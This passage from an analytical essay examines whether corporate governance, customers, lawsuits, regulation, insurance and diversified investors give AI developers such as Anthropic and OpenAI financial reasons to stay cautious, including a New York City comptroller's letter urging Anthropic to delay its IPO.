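None of these reasons involved investors. The company completed its $30 billion funding round less than two weeks before it published the revision, but no known term of that round required a weaker policy. Investors may have mattered indirectly, since a developer that falls behind its rivals will find it harder to raise money.

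The revision is therefore a limited test of the legal structure. The trust and the founders' votes protect Anthropic from its shareholders, and there is no sign that shareholders forced the change. But these protections did not preserve the promise when management decided that competition had made it unwise. The 2023 promise was only in a company policy, and under earlier versions of that policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the trust. A promise that managers and directors can rewrite is much weaker than one in the charter.

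Keeping the promise might not have made the world safer. If Anthropic had stopped while less careful developers continued, it might have lost its influence over the technology without delaying the danger much. That argument is serious, but developers could make it in almost any race, so a safety promise that they can break on those grounds offers little protection when competition is strong. Requiring the board and the trust to approve plans that rely on the argument is a partial remedy. The November training delay also fits the revised policy's condition for slowing down, since Anthropic was then among the leaders and Amodei considered the dangers serious.

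### A test for boards

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests judging a developer by whether it would keep its safety commitments after missing a revenue target. To judge this, he asks who has the authority to pause a release, whether the company can afford the pause and what happens to managers who bypass it.

Sharma wants the rules to state who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work resumes. He thinks anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". OpenAI's committee has explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic's policy names who makes the decision, but Sharma thinks investors should still ask how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

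The ranking reverses when the companies are compared on whether they have the money to delay a launch. Anthropic could pay for the 90-day delay described earlier with about 2 percent of its reserves, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round. OpenAI's committee may have the legal right to stop a model whose revenue the company urgently needs. Sharma wants an estimate before each launch of what a 90-day delay would cost, which would also cover what the company owes its customers and how the delay would affect staff pay.

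He also wants any bypass reported promptly to the responsible board committee, followed by a plan to correct it and clear consequences for whoever authorised it. The consequences may be the hardest part to apply to a founder. An ordinary manager who ignores a pause can lose a bonus or a job. But Anthropic's founders could respond to a penalty by using their votes to replace up to three directors, and OpenAI's board has already tried once to dismiss Altman. A penalty that does not depend on the board, such as a regulator's fine, would be more credible.

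## When investors and customers reward caution

A board needs less legal protection for a safety decision that also makes money. Customers may pay more for a reliable model, and a careful company may avoid lawsuits, new rules and expensive insurance. Investors who own shares in thousands of companies may also want AI developers to be careful, because a disaster would damage their other holdings. Each of these pressures discourages only some kinds of harm.

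| Source of pressure | Harms it reaches | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Errors, leaks and damage to the customer's own systems | Misuse by other customers, and dangers from models the developer uses only internally |
| Lawsuits | Injuries that victims can trace to a product | Harm with no provable cause, or beyond what the company can pay |
| Regulation | Dangers that worry officials | Dangers that officials overlook or tolerate |
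| Insurance | Losses within the policy's limit | Excluded losses, and anything above the limit |
| Diversified owners | Damage to other companies they own | Deaths and other losses that don't lower share prices |

### What business customers pay for

Anthropic argued in its prospectus that its work on safety attracts business customers. These customers have reason to pay for fewer failures, but perhaps not very much. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, and a serious failure would cost it $500,000. If a safer model lowers the yearly chance of that failure from 4 to 2 percent, the company should be willing to pay up to $10,000 more a year for it, or 1 percent of its bill. It would pay almost nothing to stop a stranger from using the same model to plan an attack on someone else.

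Some safeguards make a model less attractive to buyers. A filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions will sometimes block a chemist's harmless question, and the chemist's employer may prefer a rival model without the filter.

There is little evidence on what businesses choose in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp, reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms only weeks earlier, so the dispute did not cause a mass departure of business customers. But Ramp's figures do not include customers' reasons, and many may have preferred Claude for writing software.

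Axios thought high prices might drive some of these customers away. Michael Levine, finance chief of Fireblocks, also told the site that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on an AI developer, because another may overtake it with "the next great thing". Customers who switch that readily will reward a model that works well today but are unlikely to wait for one that is months late.

Researchers could measure how much buyers value safety with an experiment that asks purchasing managers to choose among models that differ in price, ability and safety record. They could then estimate how much ability the managers would give up, or how much more they would pay, for a better safety record.

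Customers also can't reward safety work they can't see. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, nearly the same access as its own staff. According to 字母榜, they can examine the company's internal systems and safeguards and publish their own conclusions. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can ask them to remove specific sensitive details. Their reports could let customers and investors see some of the safety investment that would otherwise be hidden, as in Stein's model, which would give managers less reason to cut it.

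### Lawsuits, regulation and insurance

Lawsuits give a developer a financial reason to prevent harm to identifiable people, such as a user who follows dangerous medical advice. They work less well when thousands of people each suffer a small loss, or when victims cannot prove which company's model an attacker used. Limited liability also caps what shareholders can lose in a very large disaster.

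Regulators can act before anyone sues. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models, which took it off the market. The White House had been concerned that users could get around the guardrails on Fable 5, and Semafor reports that Anthropic had dismissed the concern. Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing at the time, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a difficulty for its pitch to investors. Stronger guardrails or a later release might have avoided the loss, so in this case the company had a financial reason to be cautious.

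Less than four months earlier, the same government had punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude without restrictions. A developer that wanted only to please officials would have strengthened its guardrails and dropped its limits on military use. Regulation therefore rewards the precautions that the government of the day wants. Semafor adds that most of these conflicts improved Anthropic's reputation among the engineers it was trying to recruit, which helps it compete for a small number of researchers.

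Public anger can also lead to regulation. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* quotes a warning in SpaceX's prospectus that governments might restrict or prohibit AI if people came to see it as very disruptive. Protests over the dangers of nuclear power helped slow its adoption, and a frightening accident could do the same to AI, so shareholders in every AI developer have some interest in preventing one. But strategists at Morgan Stanley considered lost jobs and higher electricity bills the most important public concerns. A developer could respond to both by paying for retraining and power plants without making its models any safer.

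An insurer can turn a small reduction in risk into an immediate saving for an AI developer. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and better testing lowers the yearly chance of a full claim from 2 to 1 percent. A fair premium then falls by $5 million a year, which the developer can weigh against the cost of the tests. The saving would be the same whether the accident did $500 million of harm or $10 trillion, because the insurer pays no more than the limit. An insurer may also refuse to cover catastrophes, since one event could bankrupt it.

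### Investors who own a bit of everything

A shareholder in a single developer loses money from harm to outsiders only if the company has to pay for it. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies may bear much more of the harm. If an AI accident shut down banks and power grids, the fund would lose money on the banks and utilities it owned as well as on the developer.

Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of Anthropic and 1 percent of other companies worth $70 trillion in total. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay costs Anthropic about $20 billion, so the fund loses $200 million. Suppose also that a disaster would wipe out Anthropic and reduce the value of the other companies by a tenth. The fund would then lose $17.5 billion on Anthropic and $70 billion on the rest. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster by about 0.23 percentage points. For an investor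 who owned only the Anthropic shares, the delay would have to lower the chance by 1.14 points.

Diversified investors also have less reason to fear that customers will leave during a delay. In the earlier example, a delay cost Anthropic $107 billion, about $87 billion of it from customers who never returned. If those customers moved to Google, a fund that also owned Alphabet shares would recover part of that loss.

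Anthropic's listing gives it many more owners of this kind. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that ordinary Americans may come to own its shares through index funds, including those in their retirement plans. An index fund buys every company on a published list, so its managers cannot push Anthropic's share price down by selling in protest at a delay.

Fund managers still have little reason to press for caution. An index fund manager might charge clients 0.05 percent of their assets each year. If it persuaded a developer to take a precaution that saved those clients $1 billion, it would earn an extra $500,000 a year. Competing funds that owned the same shares would benefit too, without doing any of the work. Clients of managers who pick their own shares compare their returns with the market's, so these managers may do best by owning whichever developer beats its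 rivals.

Antitrust law also limits what diversified investors can ask for. A fund can safely urge one developer to be careful, but if several large funds press rival developers to slow down together, a court may treat this as an attempt to restrict output. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce production. Fund managers who know of that case will be reluctant to organise a slowdown in AI.

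Diversified investors may not want a joint pause anyway, because so much of the stock market's value now depends on AI. Suppose that $15 trillion of the companies' combined value comes from expected growth in AI, and that all developers pause for six weeks. If the pause cost 1.15 percent of that value, shareholders would lose about $172 billion, of which the fund would bear $1.7 billion. For the fund to break even, the pause would have to lower the chance of the disaster by about 2 percentage points, more than eight times the reduction required of a delay by Anthropic alone. A joint pause would probably reduce the danger more than one company's delay, but perhaps not eight times more. A diversified fund could therefore support caution at a single developer but oppose an industry-wide pause.

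### Mark Levine's letter

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, publicly tried to use a diversified owner's influence. As the city's elected financial officer, he oversees pension funds that serve more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August 2026. On 14 October he wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its IPO, citing growing concern about safety and security, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026).

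Levine reasoned that because Amodei had called for slower development of frontier models, Anthropic should be as cautious about when it went public. 字母榜 reports that the letter mentioned Coxon's remark, on resigning from the company, that some people there sincerely believed AI could kill everyone before 2030. The letter also cited Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade above 10 percent.

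The pension funds' $7 million stake gave Levine almost no bargaining power, since it was only about $2 of every $100,000 they managed. But they also invest in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, and Anthropic would join that index after listing. A spokesperson for Levine said the funds would then automatically become long-term investors, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026) (roughly, "New York City comptroller asks Anthropic to delay its IPO until AI risks are better controlled"). Levine therefore had a reason to object before the listing, because afterwards the funds would own the shares whether or not he was satisfied.

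New York City Comptroller Levine's argument for pausing Anthropic's IPO was partly financial. He warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could sharply lower the share price, and wanted the company to put suitable governance in place first, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) (roughly, "Levine writes to Anthropic's chief executive asking for a pause in the IPO"). As an investor, he was asking the company to give up money now to protect its later value.

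Anthropic contacted Levine within two days. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) does not say what came of the conversation. The company announced METR's access the day after Levine wrote, but Amodei had promised outside evaluators in September, so the letter is unlikely to be the reason. Levine repeated his warning at the start of November, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) (roughly, "New York's comptroller warns of weaker shareholder rights in Anthropic's offering"), but Anthropic still went public.

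A pause in the IPO might not have made AI safer. Anthropic already had enough cash to keep training models. If a long pause had left the company short of cash, it might have had to spend less on safety or rely more on Amazon and Google.

Levine also has reasons to want the AI boom to continue. He told reporters in May that Wall Street had done well largely "because we are financing the AI boom", according to City & State's *Levine* (2026). His economists thought AI was about equally likely to help or hurt the city's economy, and he wanted the city to save more in case the bubble burst. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that other public pension funds stand to gain from Anthropic's listing. An official responsible for both pensions and a city budget could lose a great deal from either an AI disaster or a slowdown.

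### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders in a listed company can submit proposals for a vote at its annual meeting. Most such votes are advisory, so directors can ignore even a majority, though a large vote against them is embarrassing. New York State's pension fund filed 28 proposals in 2025, three of them on AI transparency, according to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026). The fund focused mainly on jobs, arguing that investors need to know whether companies that replace workers with AI have a sensible strategy or are just cutting costs. Such disclosure would reveal little about the danger of a new model.

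These proposals can attract a lot of support without passing. At Apple, which has no controlling founder, 37.5 percent of the votes in 2024 favoured a report on the company's use of AI.

Votes at Meta and Alphabet are harder to interpret because their founders hold a majority of the votes. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes opposes a proposal and half of the other votes favour it, the announced result is 20 percent. To measure support among the other shareholders, one has to divide that 20 percent by the 40 percent of votes the founder doesn't hold. Microsoft and Amazon have no founder with a majority, so their results are closer to the opinion of outside investors. At Anthropic, a proposal that won 60 percent of the Class A votes but was opposed by the founders would get about 30 percent overall.

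Pension officials have also objected to founder control itself. In May 2026 Levine wrote to SpaceX with Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, and Marcie Frost, who runs California's public employee pension fund. Their funds together managed more than $1 trillion. They warned that SpaceX's planned governance would favour management more than any previous structure at that scale in the US public markets, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). SpaceX listed the following month with Musk in control.

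Stronger shareholder rights would not necessarily make Anthropic more cautious. They would help Levine if he wanted to force a delay, but they would equally help investors who wanted to stop one, and the disappointment over slower revenue growth in October suggests that more investors may oppose a delay than support one.

### Are the warnings marketing?

If caution can be profitable, a company may exaggerate the danger of its products. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, has accused AI companies of issuing warnings out of self-interest. One version of the charge is that a model dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be good enough to buy. 字母榜 calls predictions of extinction an extreme form of advertising for AI.

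*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes two other versions. In one, companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the other, they hope frightened governments will let only a few large, well-connected companies build AI, which economists call regulatory capture. Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, thinks all three versions are clearly false.

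His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. LeCun is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

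Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared developers would race each other and neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead. He made much the same case in his September 2026 essay.

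Alexander also thinks such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Levine's letter supports his view, since it used Anthropic's warnings as reasons to stop the company's IPO. The State of AI points out that Hubinger gave his estimate under his own name, while still employed, weeks before Anthropic had to file its prospectus. Someone trying to sell shares would be unlikely to choose that moment.

These arguments are strong evidence that Amodei and his colleagues did not invent the danger to make money. They are weaker against the charge that a company emphasises danger only when it helps sales. According to 字母榜, Anthropic released three new models within four weeks of Amodei's call for slower progress, beginning with Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The releases did not contradict the essay, which asked developers to slow down together, but they mean that the company had not yet lost any sales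 because of the warning. Amodei's early sincerity doesn't settle the matter either, because anyone who thought in 2013 that AI could destroy humanity also expected it to be extremely powerful, and so had a reason to start an AI company as well as to fear one.

### Telling sincere caution from profitable caution

A simple calculation shows why most safety decisions reveal little about motives. Let G be what a decision gains for shareholders, which is negative if they lose money. Let S be the expected harm it prevents to everyone else, and w the weight that the company gives to that harm compared with its own profit. The company goes ahead if

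G + wS > 0.

If G is positive, a company that doesn't care about outsiders (w = 0) will make the same decision as one that cares about them a lot. Only a decision that loses money provides evidence about w. In the earlier hypothetical delay, shareholders lost $11.25 billion overall and other people avoided $50 billion of expected harm. To choose that delay, a company would have to value each dollar of harm to others at more than 22.5 cents.

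When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, it kept a hacking tool away from attackers and showed potential customers how capable the model was. It may have wanted both results. The training delay in November is also hard to classify as a safety decision or a business decision, since it probably cost little and the shares rose that day.

Decisions that cost money and bring no publicity are more useful evidence. For example, Amodei's refusal to weaken the biological weapons filters in 2025 reduced profit margins, and customers could not see the choice. A costly delay by a developer that was behind its rivals or running out of cash would be better evidence. Internal records of the options managers considered would also be better evidence, especially if managers chose the safer option after learning that it would lose more money.

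A broken promise is harder to interpret. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the research organisation GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning when the company withdrew its release pledge in February 2026, though cynics could say that Anthropic had been cautious only while caution required little sacrifice. GovAI agreed that developers face a collective problem, noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest policy was better than a promise nobody would keep. It also pointed out that many other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, so the change could affect them too.

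The kind of danger also affects whether a delay could be advertising. If a developer publicly delays a model because it leaks private data or encourages users' delusions, the delay would be difficult to explain that way, because admitting to such a defect doesn't make the model look impressive.
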